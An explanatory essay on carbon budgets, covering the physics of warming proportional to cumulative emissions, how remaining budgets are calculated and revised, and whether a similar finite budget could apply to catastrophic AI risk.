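# Carbon budgets as a model for a finite budget of catastrophic AI risk

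## From a limit to a budget: the basic idea

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping global warming below a stated limit with a stated probability. The remaining carbon budget is the part not yet emitted by a stated date. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the remaining budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C was 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2026, a little more than three years of emissions at the present rate.

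Some writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the idea of a carbon budget. If society settled on the largest total risk of an AI catastrophe it was willing to run, governments could perhaps divide that total among the companies and countries that build and use AI systems, as they might divide the remaining tonnes of carbon dioxide. Whether this makes sense depends on what a budget is, which is easiest to see in the climate case.

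### Stock and flow

Economists distinguish a flow, an amount per unit of time, from a stock, an amount that has built up. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions are a flow, of about 42 billion tonnes in 2025. Total emissions since 1750 are a stock, which had reached about 2,560 billion tonnes by the end of 2019, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* by Allan, Arias and colleagues. It is the plain-language companion to the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

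LSE's *What is meant by ‘stock’ and ‘flow’?* uses the common analogy of a bathtub. The water stands for the greenhouse gases in the air, the taps for human emissions, and a slow drain for the oceans and plants that absorb some of the gas. The water rises as long as the taps run faster than the drain, so turning the taps down a little only slows the rise.

A carbon budget uses a cruder measure than the amount of water in the tub, because it counts everything that has ever come out of the taps, including what has since drained away. That total can only grow, unless people deliberately remove carbon dioxide from the air. We will assume for now that temperature follows this total rather than the level in the tub, since the physical reason is not obvious and takes some explaining.

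Many harms depend only on a flow. Noise from a factory, for example, harms its neighbours only while it lasts. A regulator can therefore set a maximum in decibels, and the factory may run at that maximum indefinitely, because there is no total to use up.

A stock has no such permanent allowance. Suppose that warming is T = kE, where E is cumulative emissions and k is a constant. A temperature limit T_max then allows total emissions of T_max/k. If the world has already emitted E₀, the remaining budget is T_max/k − E₀. This budget is finite, so each tonne emitted this year leaves one tonne less for later years.

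Emissions must therefore stop at some point, because any steady flow, however small, eventually exhausts a finite amount. Strictly, they must reach net zero, where people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. Delaying cuts also brings forward the date by which emissions must reach zero. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the remaining budget from the start of 2020 was 500 billion tonnes, for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Emissions were about 40 billion tonnes a year. At a constant rate, that budget would last twelve and a half years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, it would last twenty-five, until the start of 2045. If the world continued at the old rate for five years before starting to cut, it would emit 200 billion tonnes, and a straight-line decline from there would have to reach zero by the start of 2040, five years earlier than if cuts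 had begun in 2020.

This is why the Canadian Climate Institute, which calls climate change a stock problem rather than a flow problem, prefers cumulative budgets to single-year targets. A target for 2030 doesn't limit emissions in 2029 or 2031, so a country could meet it and still emit far too much overall.

The budget depends on both physics and choices that science can inform but not settle. Allan and colleagues explain that somebody first has to choose the temperature limit, the probability of staying below it, and an assumption about how far the world will cut other greenhouse gases such as methane. Requiring a two-in-three chance of staying below the limit, instead of a one-in-two chance, reduced the 2020 budget from 500 to 400 billion tonnes.

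### Pricing the damage or fixing the limit

A government can restrain a harmful activity by putting a price on each unit equal to the damage that unit does. People then continue the activity only where it is worth more to them than the price. For carbon dioxide, this price is the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of all the harm that one more tonne causes. This method doesn't fix total emissions, which depend on how people respond to the price.

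The alternative is to set the limit first and derive from it what people may still do. This method can also produce a price, but that price measures how much it costs to stay within the limit.

In 2009, Britain stopped valuing carbon by the damage it causes and began valuing it by the cost of meeting emissions limits. It kept this approach after a review, set out in the UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021). Officials start with the country's legal targets, estimate how much abatement the targets require, and set the value of carbon at the cost of the most expensive tonne of abatement needed. They preferred this method mainly because it relies less on uncertain estimates of damage and fits the legal duty to reach net zero by 2050. The value for 2025 is £273 a tonne, with a margin of 50 percent either way, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation*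 (2025).

The United States took the damage-based route in 2008, after a court ruled that federal agencies could not keep valuing climate damage at zero. *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* (Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for a tonne emitted in 2030, the Obama administration arrived at $50, the first Trump administration at $8 and the Biden administration at $62. The figures are in dollars of different years, but that explains very little of the gap. The $8 figure left out harm outside the United States. The estimate also depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future costs. At 3 percent, preventing $100 of damage a century from now justifies spending $5.20 today, while at 7 percent it justifies spending about ten cents.

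The damage-based method also produced a result that was hard to reconcile with government policy. William Nordhaus won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, and a 2020 article in State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, pointed out that the "optimal" path he highlighted in his Nobel lecture led to more than 4 °C of warming. Governments had by then agreed to stay well below 2 °C. Either the governments were far too cautious or the models had missed something. Stern and colleagues think the models missed the extreme risks, along with much else.

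Not all economists accept this. Joseph Aldy, Matthew Kotchen, Robert Stavins and James Stock defended the social cost of carbon in the journal *Science* in August 2021, and the Harvard Environmental Economics Program's *New Paper in Science Reinforces the Value of Using the Social Cost of Carbon* sets out their case. They argue that a limit is a political decision, and that a price derived from it reflects the costs of cutting emissions but not the benefits, and depends on guesses about technologies not yet on the market.

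The first of these complaints is at least half right. Anyone who prefers a limit of 1.5 °C to one of 2.5 °C has weighed damage against cost, even if not explicitly. Fixing a limit spares officials from valuing every tonne of emissions, but somebody still has to judge how much harm is too much.

The case for starting with a limit is stronger, though, when the harm may be catastrophic. To set a price based on damage, an analyst must multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that when nobody can put an upper bound on the loss and there is little experience from which to estimate the odds of the worst cases, the total depends on how the analyst treats those cases. It depends above all on the value placed on the survival of civilisation, which is presumably enormous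 and which nobody knows how to measure. A good part of carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries, so stopping emissions once the damage is plain will not undo it, as *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* in Issues in Science and Technology observes.

Economists run into similar trouble when they try to value the risk from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes an estimate that people should be willing to pay 87.5 percent of the world's consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate human extinction. That may be correct, but it is hard to imagine a finance ministry acting on it. It is easier to agree that a 10 percent chance is too high than to agree on how much removing it is worth.

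### What an AI budget would have to count

Definitions of "catastrophe" vary widely. Weitzman follows the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner in defining it as a very unlikely event that would do "a harm so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. California's 2025 law on large AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a more exact and much lower bar. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which an AI model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

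People who propose a cap on total AI risk mostly mean the risk that a large part of humanity dies or that humanity permanently loses control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The severity threshold matters because an accident that injures 51 people and human extinction could each have a 1 percent chance, but no sensible regulator would treat the two risks alike.

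The probability of catastrophe is the chance that such an event happens within a stated period. A probability of 1 percent over ten years means that if one could run the decade a hundred times from the same starting point, about one run would end in catastrophe. Nobody can do this, and there is no record of past cases to count, because humanity could suffer the worst of these events only once. The number therefore has to come from models and expert judgement.

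The risk would come from two activities. The first is the training run, which produces an AI model. Developers pass very large amounts of data through a network of simple connected units, and a program adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers usually then adjust the model with smaller rounds of training, and the California law adds the computing power for these rounds to that of the original run.

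Deployment here means any use of the trained model, including use by the developer's own staff. The California law uses the word only for making a model available to outsiders, but staff may use a powerful model for months before anyone else does, and the same law requires large developers to report on catastrophic risk from that internal use. An accounting of total risk would have to include it. A deployment can continue for years after the training run ends.

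Writers have already proposed risk budgets for AI at very different scales. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the risk of a single AI system, sets separate maximums for the risk from the data, the hardware and the model, and adds them to get the system's risk budget: B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M). At the other extreme, an unsigned website, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, draws an explicit parallel with climate. Its scheme starts with an acceptable total of AI risk, divides it among sectors of the economy, then among organisations and finally among their systems, and allows trade in permits. The site is evidence of little more than that the idea is in circulation, though it acknowledges that no instrument can measure risk the way sensors measure carbon dioxide. Other writers have proposed numerical ceilings, such as the 0.28 percent that *The Economics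 of p(doom)* derives for a one-off risk of extinction.

If society would accept only a limited total probability of an AI catastrophe, could it divide up and use that total as it might a fixed number of tonnes of carbon dioxide?

An obvious objection to the comparison is that each tonne of carbon dioxide makes the world slightly hotter, whereas a catastrophe either happens or does not. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which traces how various AI disasters might come about, does include carbon dioxide from data centres, whose harm accumulates continuously without a triggering event. But when a disaster depends on a single event, a hundred safe training runs do not add up to part of a catastrophe. If anything accumulates, it is the chance that one of the runs would go wrong.

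Probability also plays a different part in the two budgets. With a carbon budget, people choose a probability once, at the start, such as an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, and then spend tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas with a risk budget they spend the probability itself.

Answering the question therefore requires explaining why the carbon budget works, starting with the physics that makes a tonne of emissions count the same regardless of when and where it occurs. It also requires the mathematics of how separate chances of catastrophe combine into a total. Finally, it requires evidence on whether AI risk has the properties a budget needs, so that each training run and each month of deployment would use up a definite share of what remains.

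## Why warming follows total emissions

Climate scientists call the constant k in T = kE the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. It is the warming per unit of total carbon dioxide emissions. Several nonlinear processes combine to make the relation between total emissions and warming nearly linear. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps less heat than the one before, plants and oceans absorb a changing share of emissions, and the oceans take centuries to warm through.

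### How the curves cancel

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space. Scientists measure the effect as radiative forcing, the extra heat in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The gas already in the air absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths where it absorbs best, so each further tonne adds less. Forcing rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration:

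F = R ln(C/C₀)

Here C is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, C₀ is the pre-industrial amount, about 2,200 billion tonnes, and R is about 5.3 watts per square metre. Adding 400 billion tonnes to the pre-industrial air raises the forcing by 0.89 watts per square metre, but only by 0.46 if the air already holds twice as much carbon dioxide.

By itself, this would make the warming per tonne fall as emissions mounted. Two other changes work against it.

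A growing share of emissions stays in the air. Land and ocean have absorbed about 56 percent of emissions over the past six decades, leaving 44 percent in the air, according to Allan, Arias and colleagues in *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version of the IPCC's 2021 report. But seawater dissolves less carbon dioxide as it warms, and the carbon dioxide it has already absorbed reduces its chemical capacity to absorb more. *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, a chapter of the same report, estimates that by the time the concentration has doubled, the air will hold about 53 percent of all emissions up to then, give or take 6 percentage points.

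The other change is in the flow of heat into the ocean, which has absorbed more than 90 percent of the excess heat since the 1970s and so limited warming at the surface. As the upper ocean warms, however, it absorbs less heat for each degree of surface warming, so the same forcing raises surface temperatures more.

MacDougall and Friedlingstein (2015), in *The Origin and Limits of the Near Proportionality between Climate Warming and Cumulative CO2 Emissions*, put these effects into a single formula. With x = aE/C₀, where a is the share of emissions that stays in the air and E is total emissions, it reads:

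TCRE = (aR/λC₀) × [ln(1 + x)/x] × [1/(1 + κ/λ)]

Here λ is the extra heat that the Earth radiates to space for each degree of warming, and κ is the heat that the ocean takes up for each degree. The first square bracket is the effect of each tonne, which shrinks as E grows. The second is the ocean's influence, which grows because κ falls in proportion to one over the square root of time. The paper's typical values, with emissions steady at about 15 billion tonnes a year, give the following results.

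| Total emitted (billion tonnes) | Fading effect of each tonne | Ocean heat factor | Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,830 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.51 °C |
| 3,670 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.52 °C |
| 5,500 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 °C |

Total emissions triple from the top row to the bottom, and the warming per tonne barely moves.

The table keeps the airborne share fixed at 45 percent. With steady emissions, ocean heat uptake slows enough to offset the logarithm. Real emissions have grown roughly exponentially, which gives the ocean less time to warm before any given total is reached. MacDougall and Friedlingstein found that the line would then bend downward if the airborne share stayed fixed. In their climate model, the ocean absorbed a smaller fraction of emissions when emissions came faster, which raised the airborne share and kept the line nearly straight.

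This is not entirely a coincidence, because the same currents and mixing carry both heat and carbon into the deep ocean, so the uptake of both slows together. MacDougall and Friedlingstein also varied the starting amount of carbon dioxide in the air and still found a nearly straight stretch, though it covered a different range of total emissions. They concluded that the pattern may be a general feature of the Earth system. Their formula treats the ocean as a uniform slab of unlimited depth, which they call a gross oversimplification, so it explains the straight line better than it predicts the slope.

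### Measuring the slope

Before 2009, the usual measures of climate change described how much warming a given concentration of carbon dioxide causes. They did not account for how much of each emitted tonne would stay in the air. Four groups of modellers then related emissions directly to temperature.

Myles Allen and colleagues ran a simple model of the climate and carbon cycle many times, using settings consistent with observations and more complex models. They tested a wide range of emission paths, some with early peaks and some with late ones. Peak warming depended on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing. A trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3,670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, most likely led to 2 °C of peak warming from carbon dioxide, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C. REF's *Cumulative carbon emissions targets for climate policy*, a case study from Britain's national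 assessment of university research, names their paper as one of two key papers that proposed total emissions as the more robust predictor of warming.

Damon Matthews and colleagues reached the same relation in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* by combining the output of several global climate models with historical climate data, according to the press release *A new measure of global warming from carbon emissions* (2009). Their range was 0.27 to 0.57 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues used a model of intermediate complexity and varied how strongly it warmed by changing how much heat escaped to space at a given temperature. Their best estimate was 0.41 °C for the same amount. Malte Meinshausen and colleagues were more concerned with policy. To relate emissions to the chance of staying below 2 °C, they used an emulator, a fast model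 tuned to imitate slower ones, and included the other greenhouse gases.

These four results were not all independent, since Meinshausen, for example, was also an author of Allen's paper. But the IPCC lists more than a dozen later estimates by various methods, with central values from 0.30 to 0.52 °C.

In 2021, the IPCC estimated 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, with a likely range (at least a two-in-three chance) of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. A short calculation comes close to the best estimate. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air means adding about 2,200 billion tonnes. If 53 percent of emissions stay in the air, people must emit about 4,150 billion tonnes to double it. The IPCC expects about 1.8 °C of warming at the moment of doubling, which works out to 0.43 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, and its experts rounded up slightly.

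The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, those emissions will warm the planet by 0.019 °C, with a likely range of 0.011 to 0.026 °C. Ten years at that rate would add 0.19 °C. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming is actually 0.27 °C per decade, and most of the difference comes from other greenhouse gases and from cleaner air.

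The calculation also works for the past. People emitted roughly 2,180 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and the middle of the 2010s, which implies 0.98 °C of warming. The IPCC's estimate of human-caused warming for the 2010s is 1.07 °C. The two are close partly because the warming from other gases and the cooling from air pollution had nearly cancelled, so the agreement makes the calculation look slightly more accurate than it is.

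Recent work suggests that the slope is less certain than it looks. In *Role of Earth system processes in the relationship between climate change and cumulative carbon emissions*, Liddicoat, Andrews and colleagues (2026) switched six processes on or off, one at a time, in the UK's main climate model. In each run, the concentration of carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year until it quadrupled. Adding fires that burn vegetation raised the TCRE by 14.6 percent, since burnt forests store less carbon. Letting nitrogen supply limit plant growth raised it by 9.7 percent, treating scattered sunlight more realistically by 8.5 percent, and including methane from warming wetlands by 5.1 percent. The other two processes lowered it by about 1.5 percent each.

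The choice of processes mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The versions of this one model, including one with all six processes, differed by 0.24 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, compared with 0.27 °C across eleven models from different institutions. Only five of those eleven included fire, and none included wetland methane emissions that respond to climate. Many published estimates may therefore be somewhat low. Adding the percentages to the IPCC's figure would be rash, though, because the UK model already warms more per tonne than any of the other ten, and the size of each effect may differ in a model that warms less. Warming still followed total emissions in a nearly straight line in every version, so the study raises doubts only about how steep the line is.

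Forster and colleagues still used 0.45 °C in June 2026. Liddicoat and colleagues do not expect estimates from the next generation of models before 2028.

### When emissions stop

The linear relationship between total emissions and warming so far would be of limited use if much more warming were still to come. The zero emissions commitment is the further warming or cooling after carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. Two slow processes determine it. The deep ocean is still cold and keeps absorbing heat, but at a declining rate, which lets the surface warm. The ocean and plants also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which lowers its concentration in the air and weakens the forcing.

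Over the following half-century, these two effects roughly cancel. The IPCC puts the commitment at zero, with a likely range of 0.19 °C either way. That range comes from experiments in which modellers let emissions build up to a fixed total, cut them abruptly to zero and tracked the temperature for decades. Real emissions would fall gradually. In experiments that simulated a gradual decline, most of the commitment had already appeared by the time emissions reached zero.

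Because of this near-balance, the temperature levels off when net emissions reach zero. If the commitment were large and positive, temperatures would keep climbing after net zero, and people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to hold them steady. A large negative commitment would let the world go on emitting a little for a long time without further warming. If the world cut emissions by nine-tenths and held them there, the remaining emissions would still add about 0.019 °C of warming every decade.

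The "near zero" estimate is fairly uncertain, however. At the central TCRE, 0.19 °C corresponds to about 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or ten years of emissions at the present rate. Models disagree on whether the commitment is positive or negative, and most of those used to estimate it leave out thawing permafrost.

The commitment is a small difference between two large effects, and it changes with the time since emissions stopped and with how warm the planet was when they did. *TCRE and ZEC Assessment Workshop* (Jones, Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2025), the report of a World Climate Research Programme meeting held in Vienna in April 2025, describes it as "not a fundamental physical property" of the climate. In one NASA model the commitment becomes more negative at higher levels of warming, but other models do not show this pattern. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that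 anyone who quotes a figure also state the period and the level of warming.

### Where the line bends or fails

Methane does not follow the line. Chemical reactions remove it from the air after about a decade, so the amount in the air depends almost entirely on recent emissions. A herd of cattle that stays the same size sustains a roughly constant amount of methane in the air, because the old gas disappears about as fast as the animals produce new gas. The warming it causes also stays roughly constant, apart from a slow further rise as the ocean continues to warm. If the herd shrinks, some of that warming goes away. A limit on warming from methane therefore implies a limit on the yearly rate of emissions, as with factory noise.

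The difference comes from how long the gas stays in the air. Nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from fertiliser, lasts more than a century, so its warming builds up with total emissions much as carbon dioxide's does.

Governments often add the gases together anyway, by converting each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap the same heat over a hundred years, but that amount would not have the same effect on temperature. Allan and colleagues report that if the world reached and kept net zero for all greenhouse gases by this measure, the temperature would peak and then decline. Net zero for carbon dioxide alone only stops the warming that carbon dioxide causes.

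Aerosols, which are particles in smoke and other air pollution, last an even shorter time, and most of them cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In the 2010s, they and other lesser human influences were probably offsetting up to 0.8 °C of warming. Closing a coal plant ends its carbon dioxide emissions, but rain also clears its remaining aerosols from the air within weeks, and the warming they masked then appears. Forster and colleagues attribute most of the acceleration in human-caused warming since the 2000s to falling aerosol emissions. This warming doesn't contradict the TCRE, which describes carbon dioxide alone, but it means that temperatures can differ for a decade or two from what we would expect based on total carbon dioxide emissions.

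Even for carbon dioxide, warming may not stay proportional to total emissions, and permafrost, the frozen soil of the far north, is the best-studied reason. When it thaws, microbes break down the plant remains in it and release carbon dioxide and methane. MacDougall and Friedlingstein tested the effect by running a climate model at five emission rates, from about 7 to 59 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, until total emissions in each run reached about 7,000 billion tonnes. They ran each rate with and without permafrost, and at three settings for how strongly the planet warms.

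At the lowest setting, all five rates gave nearly the same straight line, with or without permafrost. At the middle setting, the lines diverged when permafrost was included. Slow emissions produced more warming than fast ones for the same total, because the soil had more time to thaw before that total was reached. At the highest setting, the lines diverged even without permafrost, as other land ecosystems lost carbon.

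The effect of permafrost was modest under more realistic conditions. When MacDougall and Friedlingstein used the four standard emission scenarios of the time, permafrost raised the slope by about 15 percent and left the lines roughly straight. Their model released more carbon from permafrost than any other land model then in use. Permafrost is a greater problem for the budget after emissions stop, because thawed soil keeps releasing carbon for centuries.

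At very high total emissions, the logarithmic effect might dominate, and each extra tonne would then warm the planet less. The IPCC has high confidence that warming stays proportional to total emissions up to about 5,500 billion tonnes and medium confidence up to 11,000 billion. People emitted about 2,640 billion tonnes between 1850 and the end of 2025, so any budget for 1.5 or 2 °C lies well within the proportional range.

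There is much less evidence on what happens when people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. Forster and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting a tonne warms it when the amounts are small, but less reasonable when they are large. Land and ocean release some of their stored carbon when the atmospheric concentration falls, and the deep ocean releases its heat slowly. In one set of model experiments, the warming per tonne of net emissions was about 10 percent higher after the switch from emitting to removing. Jones and colleagues propose a separate measure for the response to removal, which would avoid assuming that the two effects are equal.

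### What makes a budget possible

Three properties of carbon dioxide make a carbon budget possible. The first is path independence, meaning that warming depends on total emissions and not on their timing or order. Without it, a cap on the total would not determine how warm the planet became, and a regulator would have to prescribe a schedule of emissions. Carbon dioxide largely has this property, because the temperature responds to a large pulse of emissions within about ten years, so only the most recent emissions have yet to show their effect. The IPCC has medium confidence that the relation between total emissions and warming holds while emissions are falling, provided that analysts allow for the zero emissions commitment and slow processes such as permafrost thaw. It has low confidence that the relation holds after more than half a century of net removal.

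A budget also needs a common unit, so that one person's emissions can stand in for another's. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on warming whoever emits it, because winds spread the gas through the whole atmosphere within a year or two. *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* reports that the warming per tonne also does not depend on how much carbon dioxide is already in the atmosphere, so a tonne from 1900 and a tonne from 2026 count about equally. A government can therefore divide a budget, or companies can trade shares of it, without changing the global result.

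The unit is not quite perfect. Felling a forest releases carbon dioxide, but it also changes how much sunlight the ground reflects and how much water evaporates, so a tonne from deforestation affects temperature differently from a tonne from car exhausts. Emissions from changes in land use are also much harder to count than those from fossil fuels and industry. Forster and colleagues estimate that fossil fuels and industry emitted 38.6 billion tonnes in 2024, with an uncertainty of 3.1 billion. For changes in land use, mostly deforestation, they estimate 4.6 billion tonnes, with an uncertainty of 3.2 billion.

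The remaining property is that the warming from carbon dioxide is nearly permanent. After a pulse of emissions, it stays roughly constant for decades to centuries. Around half of each year's emissions soon leaves the air, and more follows over the next decades, but the surface is still catching up with the heat already trapped, which roughly offsets the loss. The budget can therefore count total emissions without subtracting the gas that later leaves the air. If the effect of each tonne faded within a few years, a limit on the yearly rate would work better, as it does for methane. The IPCC has medium confidence in its budgets for the period up to 2100, but very low confidence in them for holding the temperature steady after that, because the later behavior of permafrost and the deep ocean is too poorly understood.

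## How the remaining budget is calculated and why it changes

The simplest way to estimate the remaining budget is to divide the temperature limit by the TCRE and subtract past emissions. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, warming the planet by 1.5 °C would take about 3,330 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people have emitted about 2,770 billion tonnes since 1850, which would leave 560 billion. That is more than four times the 130 billion tonnes that Forster and colleagues published in June 2026.

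The simple method gives far too large a budget, mainly because it ignores the warming from other gases. It also relies on a reconstruction of 175 years of emissions, many of them from clearing forests before anyone kept good records. Friedlingstein and colleagues put the uncertainty in their total at about 240 billion tonnes either way, nearly twice the remaining budget. Adding recent emissions to the IPCC's 2021 estimate gives about 2,640 billion tonnes, which is lower than Friedlingstein's total by about as much as the whole remaining budget.

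### The formula

Climate scientists avoid both problems by starting from the warming that has already happened and working out how much room is left. The IPCC's 2021 report used a method from Rogelj, Forster and colleagues, in *A framework to estimate and track remaining carbon budgets*, which comes down to one line:

B = (T_lim − T_now − T_other − T_ZEC) / TCRE − E_fb

T_lim is the temperature limit, and T_now is the human-caused warming so far, averaged over the latest ten years. T_other is the further warming that scientists expect from sources other than carbon dioxide, including the loss of cooling as air pollution clears. T_ZEC is the zero emissions commitment. E_fb is an allowance, in tonnes, for processes such as permafrost thaw that the other terms leave out.

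For 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues use 1.24 °C of warming for 2016 to 2025, 0.10 °C for the other gases and a central value of zero for the zero emissions commitment. That leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide:

0.16 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 356 billion tonnes

This amount is counted from the start of 2021, the middle of the ten-year period. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and the allowance for missing feedbacks subtracts another 7 billion, which leaves 136 billion tonnes. The published figure is 130 billion, and the difference probably comes from rounding in the inputs.

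An error of 0.01 °C in any of the temperatures used in the calculation changes the remaining budget by 22 billion tonnes, about half a year of emissions. No one can measure human-caused warming that precisely. Forster and colleagues estimate it at 1.24 °C, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C, so the top of the range is already at the limit.

### What the probability covers

Raising the chance of staying below 1.5 °C from 50% to 83% cuts the budget from 130 billion tonnes to 30. The difference comes entirely from uncertainty about the TCRE, whose likely range is 0.27 to 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. To be fairly safe, an analyst assumes that emissions cause more warming and uses the top of the range. At that value, 0.16 °C allows only 254 billion tonnes from the start of 2021. Subtracting the same 220 as before leaves 34, close to the published 30.

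TCRE has a single true value, but nobody knows exactly what it is. An 83% chance means that scientists think this value is 83% likely to be low enough for the budget to keep warming below the limit. The percentage measures uncertainty about TCRE, not randomness in what happens after the emissions.

Emitting about 43 billion tonnes a year, the world used up the budget for an 83% chance around September 2026. The budget for a 90% chance was only 10 billion tonnes, which lasted until about the end of March.

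Even these figures are too generous, because the percentages leave out every other source of uncertainty. The zero emissions commitment could add or subtract 0.19 °C of warming, more than the 0.16 °C left for carbon dioxide. When Forster and colleagues include this and the uncertainties about other gases and missing feedbacks, the budgets for low limits at high probabilities become negative. A negative budget means that past emissions have already committed the world to exceeding the limit, and getting back below it would require people to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

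Skeptical Science's *Refining the remaining 1.5C ‘carbon budget’*, an earlier attempt to include more of the uncertainty, estimated a budget of 440 billion tonnes from 2020 for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, and 230 billion for a two-in-three chance. The IPCC's figures for the same date and chances were 500 billion and 400 billion. The central estimates are fairly close, but raising the chance from one-half to two-thirds reduces the Skeptical Science budget by 210 billion tonnes and the IPCC's by 100 billion.

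### Two figures for the same date

The Global Carbon Project, an international group that tracks emissions and where the carbon goes, publishes its own estimates of the remaining budget each year. Its figures for a 50% chance, from Friedlingstein and colleagues, appear below next to those of Forster and colleagues, in billion tonnes from the start of 2026.

| Limit | Forster and colleagues, 83% chance | Forster and colleagues, 67% chance | Forster and colleagues, 50% chance | Friedlingstein and colleagues, 50% chance |
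| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 °C | 30 | 80 | 130 | 170 |
| 1.7 °C | 300 | 390 | 500 | 525 |
| 2 °C | 690 | 860 | 1,050 | 1,055 |

The figure of 170 billion tonnes is an average of two older estimates. Friedlingstein and colleagues took the IPCC's 2021 budget and subtracted emissions since 2020, which left 250 billion tonnes. They then took the budget that Forster's group had published in 2025 and subtracted that year's emissions, which left 90 billion. The IPCC's number is higher mainly because it was calculated with an older version of the emulator that estimates warming from other gases.

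A month after Friedlingstein and colleagues published, Forster's group revised its budget for the start of 2026 from 90 to 130, which would have raised the average to 190.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, released in November, gives the group's latest estimate as 150 billion tonnes, without a starting date. If the group averaged the same two sources again, using the new 130 from Forster and colleagues, and subtracted 2026's emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes from each, it would get about 147 for the start of 2027. The 150 is probably that figure, rounded. If so, it is not a small increase on the 130, because it counts from a year later.

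Averaging the two estimates is a reasonable hedge if you doubt the newer emulator. Otherwise 130 billion tonnes is the better figure, because averaging gives half the weight to an estimate that later work has replaced. The choice matters little next to the other uncertainties. Friedlingstein and colleagues give both of their sources a further uncertainty of 220 billion tonnes either way, depending on what happens to gases other than carbon dioxide.

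### Why the number moves

The estimated remaining budget does not necessarily fall each year by the amount emitted. Forster's group put it at 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2025 and again a year later, although the world had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between.

According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the reason is that estimated human-caused warming rose less than expected. The estimate rose from 1.36 °C for 2024 to 1.37 °C for 2025, but at the recent rate of 0.27 °C per decade, it should have risen by almost 0.03 °C. The shortfall of about 0.017 °C is equivalent to 38 billion tonnes of emissions, nearly a full year's total. The actual calculation uses ten-year averages, so the match is less exact than it looks, but the effect is about the right size.

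The emissions of 2025 still warmed the planet and used up part of the budget. In hindsight, the budget at the start of 2025 was about 170 billion tonnes rather than 130 billion.

Revisions can also make the budget fall faster than emissions do. The IPCC's budget for the start of 2020 was 500 billion tonnes, and the latest estimate for 2026 is 130 billion, a fall of 370 billion. People emitted about 250 billion tonnes in those six years, and revisions account for the rest, roughly a third of the fall. Most of that, about 100 billion tonnes, comes from better models of aerosols. The new models imply that aerosols have been offsetting more warming than previously thought, and this warming will appear as the air gets cleaner. A higher estimate of warming so far reduced the budget by a few tens of billions more, and a newer set of emission scenarios reduced it by about 10 billion.

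The largest revision increased the budget instead. In 2018, the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C raised the remaining budget by about 300 billion tonnes, or about seven years of emissions, compared with the method of its 2013 report. The 2013 budgets came from complex climate models whose simulations began in the nineteenth century. By the 2010s, many of these simulations showed more warming than had actually occurred for the same emissions, which lowered the estimate of the remaining budget. The 2018 report started from recent observed warming, as the formula above does, so errors in simulating earlier warming mostly no longer affected the estimate.

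A budget can also stay the same while its parts change. A 2021 insider's account of the IPCC's work, published on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, compares the 2018 and 2021 budgets term by term. Scientists updated the heating effect of tens of gases, the sensitivity of the climate and the behaviour of the carbon cycle between the two reports. The net effect on expected warming from other gases was zero, which the account attributes to "pure luck". For missing feedbacks, the 2018 report recommended subtracting a flat 100 billion tonnes over this century, whereas Forster and colleagues now subtract 7 billion.

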